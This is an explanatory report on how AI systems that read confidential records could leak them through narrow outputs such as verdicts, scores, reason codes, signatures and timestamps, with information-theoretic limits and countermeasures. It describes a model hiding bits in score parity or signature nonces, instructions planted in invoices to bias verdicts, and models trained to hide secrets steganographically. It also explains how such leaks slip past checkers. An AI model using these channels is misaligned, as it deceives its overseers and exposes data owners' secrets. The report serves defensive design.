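# Covert Leakage Through Verdicts, Scores and Fixed Templates from AI Systems That Read Secrets

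## What it means for a verdict-only AI system to leak

Covert leakage occurs when confidential information escapes from a computer system by a route that the system's design does not permit to carry it. This report concerns AI models that read secret data and may answer only in a narrow form, such as a verdict, a score or a template with fixed fields. Proposals for company audits and treaty inspections rely on such models to give an inspector the answer to an agreed question while keeping the rest of the owner's data private. Whether the rest stays private depends on what information an answer can carry beyond its plain meaning.

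### The confinement problem

Computer scientists encountered this problem long before language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program, called the service, that someone else owns. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly, which leaves wrong outputs as evidence, or by passing the data to its owner, which the customer usually won't notice. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and required a solution to stop any confined program from leaking, even one written to leak.

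Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are crude, such as when the service writes the data to a file that its owner can open, or stores the data and returns it when the owner next calls. The list also includes subtle leaks. For example, a service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy reading and writing, so that another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

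A service's bill is the leak that most resembles a verdict. The service's owner must get a copy, so nobody can simply forbid it, and the service can encode data in the amount it charges. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and thought that removing it altogether would take much more.

Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the customer, not the service, determines what goes into any such channel. This is feasible for bills, because the vendor can publish its prices and the customer or a trusted intermediary can work out the sum. Verdicts can't be masked this way, because if a trusted intermediary could compute the verdict from a published rule, nobody would need the model. Lampson also offered an easier alternative for customers willing to accept some leakage, which is to limit how much can get out. A narrow output format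 is an attempt to set such a limit.

### A compliance check

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company obeys a rule, but the company refuses to hand over its records. They agree to have a language model read the records on an isolated machine and return three things: a verdict (compliant, non-compliant or undetermined), a risk score from 0 to 100, and one of 16 reason codes, each standing for a fixed phrase such as "Records incomplete". The records also contain information that doesn't concern the regulator, including prices, customers' names and plans for a merger.

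The output alphabet is the set of distinguishable outputs the system can emit. If the format allows every combination of fields, there are 3 × 101 × 16 = 4,848 of them. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If the regulator thought a merger exactly as likely as not, learning the answer would give it one bit. A single output chosen from 4,848 can carry at most a little over 12 bits.

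Much of what the regulator learns is legitimate, because the company agreed to disclose it. The regulator learns from the answer "non-compliant, 71, code 4" that the company broke the rule and roughly how serious the matter is. This is overt disclosure, meaning what the permitted answer reveals when the system gives it honestly.

In *Covert Channel Capacity*, Millen says that information has flowed if an observer can deduce something about another user's inputs from the outputs. This test doesn't separate leaks from overt disclosure, because every useful verdict depends on the records and would count as a leak. Millen also describes an older idea, from Jones and Lipton, that fits better. They treated a security policy as a function that censors the input, and called a protection mechanism sound if the user could have obtained the same results from the censored input alone. In the compliance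 check, the censored version of the records is the correct answer, so the system is sound if someone who knew only that answer could have produced the same output.

This works reasonably well for the verdict but less well for the score, because a competent assessor might defend 68 as readily as 73, so the "correct answer" is a range. The system has to pick one number from that range, and the records can influence its choice in ways that have nothing to do with risk.

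### Routes out of the system

Suppose the model gives an even score when the company is planning a merger and an odd score when it is not. Both 70 and 71 are fair assessments of the risk, so the regulator gets an honest answer either way. But a regulator who knows the convention also learns whether a merger is planned, which is one bit of information. This is a covert channel, a route out of the system that carries information the design does not permit it to carry.

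Writers on security have used "covert" in several narrower senses. Lampson kept it for channels that nobody intended for information transfer, such as the load on the machine, and counted the bill for a service among the "legitimate" channels. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* describes a later shift in usage, in which smuggling data inside permitted messages came to be called "information hiding" and "covert channel" came to mean communication through shared resources. The *covert channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, requires two cooperating entities.

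The most useful definition for verdict systems comes from the US Defense Department's old criteria for trusted computers, which define a covert channel as one that transfers information in violation of the security policy. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, concludes that the same flow can be covert under one policy and authorised under another. The parity of a risk score becomes a covert channel when it conveys information about mergers, because the agreement entitles the regulator to learn about risk but not about mergers.

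Hiding the merger in the score is also an example of steganography, which means hiding a message inside an output that looks ordinary. Anyone who doesn't know the convention sees only a risk score. Covert channels don't have to use steganography. If the regulator pays for the model by the amount of text it generates, including working that the regulator never sees, then the invoice reveals the length of that working and can carry a message, as the bill could in Lampson's example.

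A side channel is a physical or operational trace that reveals secrets even if no one intends to send them. NIST's *side channel* entry lists running time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. If the compliance check takes one minute for a company with few contracts and twenty minutes for a company with thousands, the regulator can estimate the number of contracts by timing the check. The same trace can also be used deliberately. A model that paused to signal the merger would be using response time as a covert channel.

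Cryptography adds an easily overlooked way to leak. The regulator will probably want proof that the company did not alter the answer on its way out, so the system attaches a digital signature. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that signatures can carry hidden messages. Simmons first thought of the trick as a way to cheat in schemes for verifying arms treaties, where a missile-counting sensor with a one-bit answer turned out to have room for ten more bits. In the simplest version, every message has two valid encryptions that decrypt to the same text. A monitor who decrypts either one sees the expected message, while the intended reader learns one bit from which encryption arrived.

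Practical signature schemes leave far more room for hidden data. In Taher ElGamal's scheme, the signer holds a secret number u and picks a fresh random number r for each message m. The signature is two numbers: x, a public base raised to the power r modulo a prime p, and y, which the signer finds by solving m = ux + ry (mod p − 1). Simmons's signer uses a hidden message as r. The signature still passes every public test, and an accomplice who knows u recovers the hidden message by solving the same equation for r. This is a subliminal channel, which carries a hidden message in the free choices of a cryptographic protocol. It can hold as much as the signed message. The signature in the compliance check therefore belongs to the output alphabet, and a count of 4,848 outputs that excludes it is far too low.

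### Sender, receiver and checker

The receiver is the party that reads the outputs and extracts information it was not meant to have. In the compliance check, this could be the regulator, a dishonest employee of the regulator, or anyone if the regulator publishes its verdicts. The receiver may also be the intended recipient, who gets both the permitted answer and the hidden one from the same output.

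The checker is the person or program that inspects each answer for the company before release. It can confirm that the answer has the right form and, with access to the records, that it is fair. If the checker agrees that a score of 71 is fair, it has no grounds to block the score, whatever the model's reason for giving 71 rather than 70. Simmons's monitor was in the same position, since it correctly concluded that the message itself concealed nothing.

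The sender is less obvious. The nearest equivalent of Lampson's service owner is the model's supplier, who can train the model to encode what it reads and then needs only to see the outputs. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this kind of training by fine-tuning open models to take secrets from the prompt and hide them in ordinary-looking text.

An outsider can also become a sender without modifying the model. Company records contain a lot of text that other people wrote, such as emails and invoices, and any of it may include instructions to the model that reads it, a technique called prompt injection. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed keeping a model that reads untrusted text away from all tools and never passing its raw output to a more privileged model, unless ordinary software can verify that the output is one of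 a fixed set of categories. This exception is reasonable if the goal is to block new malicious instructions, since a category name has no room for them, but it doesn't protect secrets. An invoice could contain a hidden instruction to prefer reason code 3 over code 5 whenever the records mention a merger, and both codes would pass the check.

The model might be the sender, if training unintentionally gave it a tendency to pass information on. The receiver could then be another AI system that reads the verdicts. Meier and colleagues cite 2024 work by Mathew and colleagues and by Motwani and colleagues on how hidden channels might arise, or be trained, between models without human oversight.

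Finally, a leak may have no sender. A model's outputs can depend on a secret just because the secret was in the model's context. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave commercial models a number to protect and then made unrelated, harmless requests. The models refused to state the number when asked directly, but their answers to the harmless requests varied with it enough for a trained decoder to reconstruct short numbers from most of the models. The attacker didn't need to share a code with the model, because it had learned the pattern beforehand by querying the same model with secrets it chose. In the compliance check, the equivalent would be scores that run a point or two higher when the records mention a merger, which the regulator discovers by testing the model on invented companies. NIST's requirement of two cooperating entities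 would exclude such a case, even though the company's loss is the same whether or not anyone intended it, and this is a good reason to prefer the definition based on policy.

### Why a fixed form leaves a choice

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. In constrained decoding, before each draw, software works out which tokens the required format allows next, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to one. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) gives the new probability of a permitted token v as p(v)/Z, where p(v) is its original probability and Z is the total original probability of all permitted tokens. *Efficient Guided Generation for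 Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) made the method fast by turning the format into a finite-state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them, and indexing in advance which tokens each state allows.

Suppose each verdict in the verdict field is a single token, and the model gives "non-compliant" a probability of 0.5, "compliant" 0.2 and "undetermined" 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 spread over words that the format forbids. Constraining the output removes the forbidden words and raises the three probabilities to 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, but "non-compliant" is still two and a half times as likely as "compliant". If a supplier's training or a planted instruction had biased the model towards one permitted verdict, the constraint would leave that bias unchanged.

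*Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by limiting its guarantees to what the decoder can emit, as opposed to what the model is likely to emit. It also measures the freedom a format leaves by summing the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step. Fixed text adds zero because only one token is permitted at each step. In the compliance check, the punctuation and field names therefore add nothing, and all the freedom is in the verdict, the score and the reason code.

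Le's experiments show how much answers can vary within a fixed structure. Le changed only the name of one field in the required format, from "steps" to an instruction to reason step by step. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, while another's fell from about 60% to 48%. All of those answers could still fit the format. If a field's name can change the answers that much, there is no reason to expect the format to prevent the contents of the records from changing them too.

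Commercial systems do not always enforce the fixed form. The documentation for one of them, Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, lists several gaps. The format language cannot set a minimum or maximum for a number, so the designer of the compliance check would have to list all 101 scores or test the range afterwards. A refusal overrides the format, and an answer that hits the length limit may be cut off. Capitalisation can vary, so "Records incomplete" may come out as "Records Incomplete" with no error. The format also does not constrain the model's preliminary reasoning, which the company would have to withhold. Each variation that reaches the regulator enlarges the output alphabet beyond the 4,848 answers in the agreement, even if only a capital letter changes.

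## A one-bit answer with room for ten more: the missile-counting sensor

The data sent with an answer can add far more room for hidden information than a stray capital letter does. Cryptographers learned this from a late-1970s plan for counting American nuclear missiles, in which each answer was a single bit.

### 100 missiles in 1,000 silos

Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a Carter administration proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union help each other count their intercontinental missiles. The Americans also wanted their missiles to survive a surprise attack, so they planned to move 100 of them at random around a field of 1,000 silos, using giant trucks that would look the same to observers whether loaded or empty. A Soviet first strike would then have to destroy all 1,000 silos, which seemed impractical.

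The Soviets needed to know that the field held no more than 100 missiles, but the Americans could not let them learn which silos were full. The proposed solution was to put a Soviet sensor in every silo. Each sensor would detect whether a missile was there, sign that one bit and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility. The signature was necessary because neither side trusted the other. Simmons (1998) explains in *The history of subliminal channels* that the Soviets had to be able to verify each message and the Americans had to be unable to forge one, because otherwise the Americans could have reported any silo as empty.

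Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If each sensor could slip ten extra bits past the monitoring facility, Moscow would have 100 targets instead of 1,000. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues point out in *The Newton Channel* that even a few hidden bits per message would reveal a sensor's location over time. Sensors stay put while missiles move, so once Moscow had matched a sensor to its silo, that sensor's legitimate answers would give away any missile that arrived there later.

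### Covert bits at the expense of authentication

Gustavus Simmons, who found the flaw, was a mathematician at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons* (2024) credits him with many of the authentication protocols behind nuclear arms treaties.

Simmons's argument starts from the fact that sending m bits of content with n bits of authentication takes at least m + n bits. The extra n bits give the receiver no new information. They work because the receiver accepts only a small share of all possible messages, so a forger's guess will nearly always be rejected. In his example, the sender adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit number and encrypts all 64 bits. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible ciphertexts, only 2⁴⁸ decrypt to a string ending in 16 zeros, so a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

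The monitoring facility holds the decryption key and can read every message before passing it on. This depends on public-key cryptography, in which the key that decrypts messages can't be used to create them. Under an older single-key system, anyone with the key can also forge messages, so the facility could have received it only after each exchange and would have had to trust the sender until then.

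The one-bit trick described earlier gives every message two valid encryptions, which doubles the number of acceptable ciphertexts to 2⁴⁹ and also doubles the forger's chance of success. Simmons showed that c covert bits leave only n − c bits of authentication. Ten covert bits in this example would require 1,024 valid encryptions of each message, and a random forgery would succeed once in 64 tries. The hidden channel would have weakened the Soviets' protection against American forgeries.

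In later signature schemes, hiding bits can weaken protection against forgery less. A message signed with ElGamal's scheme consists of three numbers of roughly equal length. By Simmons's count, a third of the bits carry content, a third provide authentication and the rest are wasted. Hiding a message in the random number used for signing takes up the wasted third, so it doesn't make forgery easier for outsiders. But the accomplice has to hold the signing key, and can therefore forge signatures at will.

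### Searching for a signature with the right bits

A signer can also hide bits without sharing the key. *Nuclear Command and Control* illustrates this with the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA). The missile sensor would have used something else, because DSA only became a US standard in the 1990s.

DSA has three public numbers: a prime p, a smaller prime q that divides p − 1, and a number g whose powers modulo p repeat after q steps. For each message, the signer picks a nonce k, which is a random number for one-time use, and computes the first half of the signature:

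r = (gᵏ mod p) mod q

The second half ties r to the message and to the signer's secret key. Almost any k will produce a valid signature, and r varies roughly at random as k changes. To send ten hidden bits, the signer and an accomplice agree in advance on ten positions in r, such as bits 72 to 81. The signer then tries one nonce after another until those positions hold the hidden bits, and completes the signature as usual.

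For example, let p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2, and suppose the accomplice reads the last two binary digits of r. A signer who wants to send "11" tries k = 1 through 6 in order and gets r = 2, 4, 8, 5, 9 and 7. In binary, the first five values end in 10, 00, 00, 01 and 01, so the signer discards them. The sixth is 111, which ends in 11, so the signer uses k = 6.

With numbers of realistic size, hiding ten bits takes about a thousand tries on average, and each further bit doubles the work. Twenty bits take about a million tries, which is feasible, but a hundred bits would take far too many. A checker sees only one valid signature with a random-looking r, as an honest signer would produce.

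How much a signature can leak also depends on its public numbers. May (1993), in *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*, reproduced the abstract of a preprint in which Simmons called DSA "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications discovered to date". Anderson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after finding another channel in ElGamal's original scheme. If p − 1 has enough fairly small prime factors, the signer can hide a message in the nonce's remainder modulo their product, and anyone who does the computation can recover it. With a prime suggested in the DSA standard, an ElGamal signature would carry more than 160 bits this way, and the signer would give away only part of the secret key. DSA avoids this channel by working in a group of prime order. A checker who approved "ElGamal signatures" without examining p could therefore miss a large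 channel.

### Doubts about the history

The mathematics is sound, but the history is poorly documented. Simmons dated the plan to 1978 and named the missile as the Minuteman. On ScienceBlogs, Klaus Schmeh, who wrote a book on hidden messages, reports a reader's objection that SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, did not require cuts to Minuteman missiles. Schmeh suggests that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, another US missile. There is some support for this in a magazine article from the period, Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*, which uses the phrase "shell game" for a plan to shuttle MX missiles between protected shelters. The question remains open because an earlier version of the plan could have involved the Minuteman.

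It is also unclear how the original attack worked. According to Schmeh, Simmons wrote his account some 20 years after the discovery and included illustrations based on notes he no longer understood. Anderson and colleagues say that an early sensor design relied on discrete logarithms, the same kind of mathematics as DSA, whereas the secure example in Simmons's first paper on the subject relied on the difficulty of factoring. Schmeh also reports that each unit stored a serial number and that only the Americans knew which silo it belonged to. If so, a sealed unit would have needed some other way to determine its location before it could leak it to Moscow.

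The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, apparently accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. The plan never went ahead, which Simmons attributed to its cost, not to the flaw. The case shows that a design approved by experts had room for a hidden message, though nobody ever sent one.

### Signatures that leave no choice

*Nuclear Command and Control* remedies this by using a deterministic signature scheme, such as RSA, instead of one that uses a random nonce. If each message has exactly one valid signature, the signature doesn't increase the number of possible outputs, however long it is.

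Few current schemes meet that standard. NIST (2023) approves three for new signatures: RSA, ECDSA (a version of DSA that uses elliptic curves) and EdDSA (a faster elliptic-curve scheme). It keeps DSA only for verifying old signatures. A Federal Register notice (2023) describes EdDSA as deterministic and mentions a deterministic variant of ECDSA. *Zirah* (2026) explains that ML-DSA, a newer standard meant to resist quantum computers, has a deterministic variant and a "hedged" one that mixes in fresh randomness.

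| Scheme | Random choice when signing | Only one valid signature per message? |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, PKCS #1 v1.5 padding | None | Yes, with a properly generated key |
| RSA, PSS padding | Random salt, which any verifier can recover | No |
| ECDSA | Random nonce, or none in the deterministic variant | No |
| EdDSA | None | No |
| ML-DSA | Fresh randomness, or none in the deterministic variant | No |

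Deterministic signing does not by itself prevent hidden messages, as EdDSA shows. An honest signer computes the nonce from the message and the private key. But a verifier doesn't have that key, so it cannot tell whether the signer followed this rule, as Hartl (2018) notes in *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures*. A dishonest signer can use a hidden message as the nonce, and the signature will still pass. In Ed25519, the most common version, a 512-bit signature can carry about 252 hidden bits to a receiver who knows the signing key. A receiver without the key can still get a few bits if the signer searches for them, as in DSA. The deterministic variants of ECDSA and ML-DSA have the same weakness, because their rules also depend on a secret.

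Hartl reviews several ways to close the channel in EdDSA. The signer can commit to a list of nonces in advance and use them in order, which leaves one valid signature per message but limits how many messages it can sign. The signer and the checker can each contribute a random factor to the nonce, with the signer fixing its factor before it learns the checker's. The full version of this protocol requires them to exchange six messages per signature. The signer can also prove that it derived the nonce by a fixed rule. This proof is several megabytes, and the checker removes it after verifying it.

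In *Subliminal Channels in High-Speed Signatures*, the article version of this work, Hartl, Annessi and Zseby (2018) conclude that no existing countermeasure is sufficient for network protocols. Their examples include power-grid sensors, which may send dozens of signed measurements a second. Their conclusion is too pessimistic for audits, because an AI system that returns one verdict a month could easily handle six messages or a few megabytes.

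A bigger obstacle may be that security engineers now have good reasons to put randomness back. Deterministic signing repeats the same calculation whenever it signs the same message, which helps an attacker who can measure or disturb the device. *Hedged ECDSA and EdDSA Signatures* (Preuß Mattsson, 2024) therefore recommends adding fresh randomness to both schemes. With deterministic EdDSA, an auditor who holds the private key can recompute each signature to see whether the signer cheated. Fresh randomness removes this check, which makes hidden messages harder to catch.

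### Signing an AI system's verdict

In a later summary, Simmons extends the warning beyond signatures to anything redundant that accompanies a message, including error-correcting codes. An AI verdict for an auditor or a treaty inspector would probably arrive with a signature, an attestation and a timestamp, each of which can contain more bits than the verdict.

In the compliance check, an Ed25519 signature could carry about 252 hidden bits, some twenty times as many as the answer. The signature would normally be computed by ordinary software rather than the language model, and that software can hide in it only the data it has access to. The company should therefore run the signing software on a separate machine that receives the approved answer but has no access to the records. The missile plan had no such separation, because the same sealed Soviet unit detected the missile and signed the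 result. A separate signer could still leak its own key, which would let the receiver forge verdicts but would not expose the records.

An attestation is a signed statement from a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a computation and proves to outsiders which code ran. It typically includes a field that the running program fills in to tie the statement to a particular answer. The checker has to know exactly what belongs in that field, such as a digest of the answer and a random number that the regulator supplied beforehand. The hardware's own signature is harder to control, because the manufacturer chooses the scheme. The machine could issue its attestation before anyone loads the records, so that the signature can't contain anything from them, but the regulator would then need some other assurance that the machine stayed unchanged afterwards. A list of nonces is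 also much safer if the signer compiles it before the records are loaded. Hartl's main objection to such lists is that the signer can hide information while compiling them, but a signer that hasn't yet seen the records can't include information from them.

A timestamp that records milliseconds has 1,000 possible values within each second, which is almost ten bits, enough to number the silos. The signer can choose a value by delaying its verdict, and nobody would notice a delay of half a second. RSA doesn't solve this, because each timestamp gives a different signature, so the signer can search through 1,000 signatures just as it would search through nonces. Timestamps also defeat the simplest test for cheating in EdDSA, which is to look for two identical messages with different signatures, because messages with different timestamps are never identical. The company can avoid both problems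 by having its own clock supply the timestamp after the checker has approved the answer, and by giving only the date, in one permitted format.

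## How many bits a narrow output can carry

Suppose the company has dealt with the signature, the attestation and the timestamp, so that the regulator receives only one of the 4,848 permitted answers. The model can still hide information in its choice of answer, but the number of possible answers limits how much it can leak, regardless of the code used or how capable the model is.

### The ceiling on one answer

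The entropy of an output measures how uncertain an observer is about it before seeing it. If each possible output y has probability p(y), the entropy H(Y) is the sum of p(y) × log₂(1/p(y)) over all possible outputs. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a flip that always lands heads has none.

Mutual information measures how much the output Y reveals, on average, about a secret S, such as the contents of the company's records:

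I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S)

The last term is the uncertainty about the output that would remain for someone who had already read the records, for example because the model chooses partly at random. This can't be negative, so the mutual information is at most H(Y). Entropy is highest when all outputs are equally likely, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. Therefore:

I(S; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂(number of possible outputs)

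One output of the compliance check can carry at most log₂ 4,848 bits, or 12.24 bits. The verdict contributes 1.58 of these, the score 6.66 and the reason code 4. This limit, called the output bandwidth, covers overt disclosure and hidden messages together. It holds only if the regulator can't tell answers apart in some other way, such as by when they arrive.

The number of bits an answer can carry does not depend on how much data the system read to produce it. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents, uses this fact in a protocol where a public agent draws up a menu of N options and an agent with private data picks one. The choice carries at most log₂ N bits, even if the private agent read a whole archive to make it. If the private agent starts the exchange by sending instructions, those also count toward the bits it can reveal.

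An honest model usually sends much less information than the maximum. If 95% of companies are compliant, 4% non-compliant and 1% undetermined, an honest verdict carries only about a third of a bit on average, because the regulator can nearly always predict it. But a dishonest model could use the three verdicts equally often and send 1.58 bits each time. A company that wants a guaranteed limit on leakage therefore has to calculate it from the number of possible outputs, because the entropy of honest answers applies only if the model is honest.

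Counting is also easier than estimating probabilities. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) puts a fixed filter between a language model and the outside world, which converts the model's output into one of a known set of typed messages. Software can then list the messages that can get through, and the logarithm of their number is the limit. Removing combinations from that list lowers the limit. For instance, if the agreement tied each verdict to its own range of scores, the score would determine the verdict, and the compliance check would have 1,616 possible outputs instead of 4,848. The limit would fall to 10.66 bits, and the regulator would still receive every field.

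The model's input also limits leakage, because an answer can't reveal more about a secret than the model learned about it. *L3M* therefore proposes counting private data against an agent's allowance when the agent reads it. By the time the agent produces an output, nobody can tell which parts of it came from which source. No output format can leak a file that the model never received and can't infer from the others, so the records for the compliance check should leave out merger plans if the model doesn't need them.

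The compliance check could release 4,469 bits in a year of daily reports, enough for seventeen 256-bit encryption keys or about 560 characters of plain text. At that rate, releasing a terabyte of AI model weights, which is eight trillion bits, would take about 1.8 billion years. A narrow format therefore protects bulk data extremely well but gives much less protection to a secret as short as a sentence.

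### The chance of guessing a secret

Mutual information is an average, so it can understate a serious leak. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, compares two programs that handle a secret number, here taken to be a 256-bit key. The first program publishes the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise publishes the number 1. The second always publishes the last 33 bits. By mutual information, the second leaks slightly more (33 bits versus about 32.2), even though the first reveals the entire key one time in eight and the second leaves an attacker with a 1 in 2²²³ chance of guessing the rest.

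Smith proposed measuring the chance that an attacker guesses the secret correctly in one try. Before seeing any output, the attacker's best strategy is to name the likeliest secret. Smith calls the probability of success V(S), the vulnerability of the secret. After seeing an output y, the attacker names the secret that is likeliest given y. Averaged over all outputs, the chance of success is:

V(S|Y) = Σ over y of the largest value of P(s) × P(y|s) among all secrets s

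P(y|s) is never more than 1, so each term of this sum is at most V(S). There is one term for each possible output, which gives the guessing version of the ceiling:

V(S|Y) ≤ (number of possible outputs) × V(S)

For example, if six people each vote for candidate A or B by tossing a coin, an outsider has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing all six votes. The tally for A can take seven values, from 0 to 6. Someone who hears the tally has, on average, a 7 in 64 chance of guessing them all, seven times the original chance.

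Smith proved that the limit is exact when the secrets are equally likely and the program is deterministic. *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on deriving cryptographic keys from noisy data such as fingerprints, proves that the upper limit holds whatever the secrets' probabilities. It also covers an attacker who already holds earlier outputs, which matters when a regulator receives a report every day.

For long random secrets, the guessing limit is much more reassuring than the average. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses mutual information to calculate how many messages it takes to smuggle out a secret with q equally likely values. If each message carries at most C bits and the receiver accepts an error probability of ε, the number of messages n must satisfy:

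n ≥ (log₂ q − h(ε) − ε log₂(q − 1)) / C

Here h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For a 256-bit key and a receiver who accepts a 50% chance of error, the formula gives a minimum of 11 compliance reports. But 11 reports would be almost useless, because the guessing limit caps the receiver's chance of success at 1 in 2¹²¹. After 20 reports the limit is still only about 1 in 2,250, but the 21st could complete the key.

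The guessing limit caps how many times a report can multiply the chance of guessing a secret, so it offers little protection for secrets that are already easy to guess. If the regulator thinks a merger is as likely as not, it has a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and doubling that gives certainty. A six-digit code is better protected, because one report can raise the chance of guessing it from one in a million to at most about 0.5%.

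Receivers may want something other than the exact secret. For example, a competitor who learns a contract price to within 5% has most of what it needs. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) lets the analyst specify what each guess is worth to the attacker. This covers approximate guesses, guesses about part of the secret, and attackers who get several tries. The same multiplier applies to all these goals as long as no guess has a negative value, because the proof above uses only the fact that P(y|s) is at most 1.

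The danger of a leak also depends on the penalty for a wrong guess. Smith compares the program that publishes a whole key one time in eight with another that always publishes everything except the last three bits. The two have almost the same leakage by the guessing measure. An attacker who can try several keys would prefer the second, since only eight candidates remain. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first may be more dangerous, because the attacker can wait until they know they have the right key.

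### Short secrets and the small message criterion

Security engineers traditionally judged a covert channel by its capacity, the highest long-run rate at which it can carry information reliably. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) showed that a channel with zero capacity can still deliver a damaging message.

Their example sends one bit at a time without error, but each bit takes twice as long as the one before. The first takes 1 tick (their unit of time), the second 2, the third 4 and the fourth 8. After n bits, 2ⁿ − 1 ticks have passed. The average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), approaches zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. Yet the first four bits arrive intact within 15 ticks. They also describe a channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, because capacity measures the rate over unlimited time.

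Moskowitz and Kang proposed supplementing capacity with a "small message criterion", which sets how much covert leakage of a short message is tolerable. The criterion covers the message's length, how long it takes to leak, and how accurately it arrives. Applying this to the compliance check means listing the company's secrets by size and working out how soon each could leak.

| Secret | Size in bits | Fewest reports needed | Time with daily reports |
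|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a merger is planned | 1 | 1 | 1 day |
| Which of 4,000 listed companies is the target | 12 | 1 | 1 day |
| A six-digit access code | 20 | 2 | 2 days |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 21 | 3 weeks |
| A one-megabyte customer list, already compressed | 8 million | 653,000 | 1,800 years |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 653 billion | 1.8 billion years |

These figures apply if a dishonest sender can give any possible answer, including false ones. A checker who rejects unfair scores would slow the leak, but the first row would hardly change, because choosing between 70 and 71 is enough to reveal whether a merger is planned.

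The time a leak takes matters because some secrets expire. A merger plan is valuable until the company announces it, and a key is valuable until the company replaces it. Replacing all keys every two weeks would prevent a complete key from leaking through daily reports, since 14 reports carry only 171 bits. The company can't replace its customers' names in the same way.

An unreliable hint may carry little information and still be valuable. Millen calculated that a channel that carries one binary digit and flips it with probability q has a capacity of 1 − h(q) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. A hint about the merger that is right three times out of four therefore carries only 0.19 bits. But moving from even odds to three in four could be worth a great deal of money to a share trader. A company that set its limit at, say, half a bit per report would let this hint through.

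### How answers add up

Limits on single answers add up over a series. For n answers Y₁ to Yₙ, the chain rule of information theory gives:

I(S; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = I(S; Y₁) + I(S; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(S; Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

Each term is the new information in one answer, given the earlier ones, and none can exceed the output bandwidth, so the total for n answers is at most n × log₂(number of possible outputs). This holds even if the regulator chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. The guessing multipliers combine by multiplication, so two compliance reports could raise the chance of a correct guess by a factor of up to 4,848², or about 23.5 million.

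Twenty honest yes/no answers can single out one record in a million, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Suppose the regulator may ask whether a particular contract is worth more than a sum of its choosing. It starts with £500,000, moves to £250,000 or £750,000 depending on the answer, and halves the remaining range each time. If the price is a whole number of pounds up to a million, twenty questions determine it exactly. Every answer is correct and permitted, and the price leaks without any covert channel because the receiver can choose the questions.

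How much a series of answers reveals can depend heavily on the form of the questions. If the regulator could only ask "Is the price exactly £412,350?", twenty answers would rule out twenty prices at most. Smith contrasts this kind of question, which is like guessing a password, with binary search. After k questions, binary search can divide the possible secrets into 2ᵏ groups, while password guesses can divide them into only k + 1. Yet by the guessing measure, a single question of either kind leaks one bit. A per-answer limit therefore can't distinguish a harmless series of questions from a damaging one. The company has to assume the worst series the rules allow, or agree the questions in advance.

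Cryptographers have long designed encryption schemes that remain secure despite a limited amount of total leakage. In the bounded-leakage model, which *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* describes, an attacker may repeatedly choose any function of a secret key and learn its value, adapting each choice to earlier answers. The only restriction is that the answers total no more than a set number of bits over the key's lifetime. Cryptographers can make a key longer to allow for this leakage, but a company has no similar way to make its merger plan harder to guess.

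### Bits leaked per query

Real leaks often consist of many weak hints rather than a few clear answers. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied how the number of queries an attacker needs depends on the information in each reply. Their main formula puts the minimum number of queries at

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

where ε is the attacker's permitted chance of error and I is the number of bits leaked per query. Halving the leak doubles the work.

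The formula is a useful rule of thumb, but it isn't a valid minimum in general. If a model answers truthfully about a yes/no secret, one query reveals the secret without error, but the formula gives a minimum of ten queries for an error rate of one in a thousand. The formula can also fail when replies are noisy. If each reply is an independent hint about a merger and is right three times out of four, the formula gives a minimum of 36 queries for 99% accuracy, but a majority vote over 19 hints is already that accurate.

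Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a second version, which is safer to rely on. For a secret with K equally likely values, it is

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

For a million records, clear yes/no answers and an error of 1%, this gives a minimum of 19 questions, close to the 20 that binary search needs.

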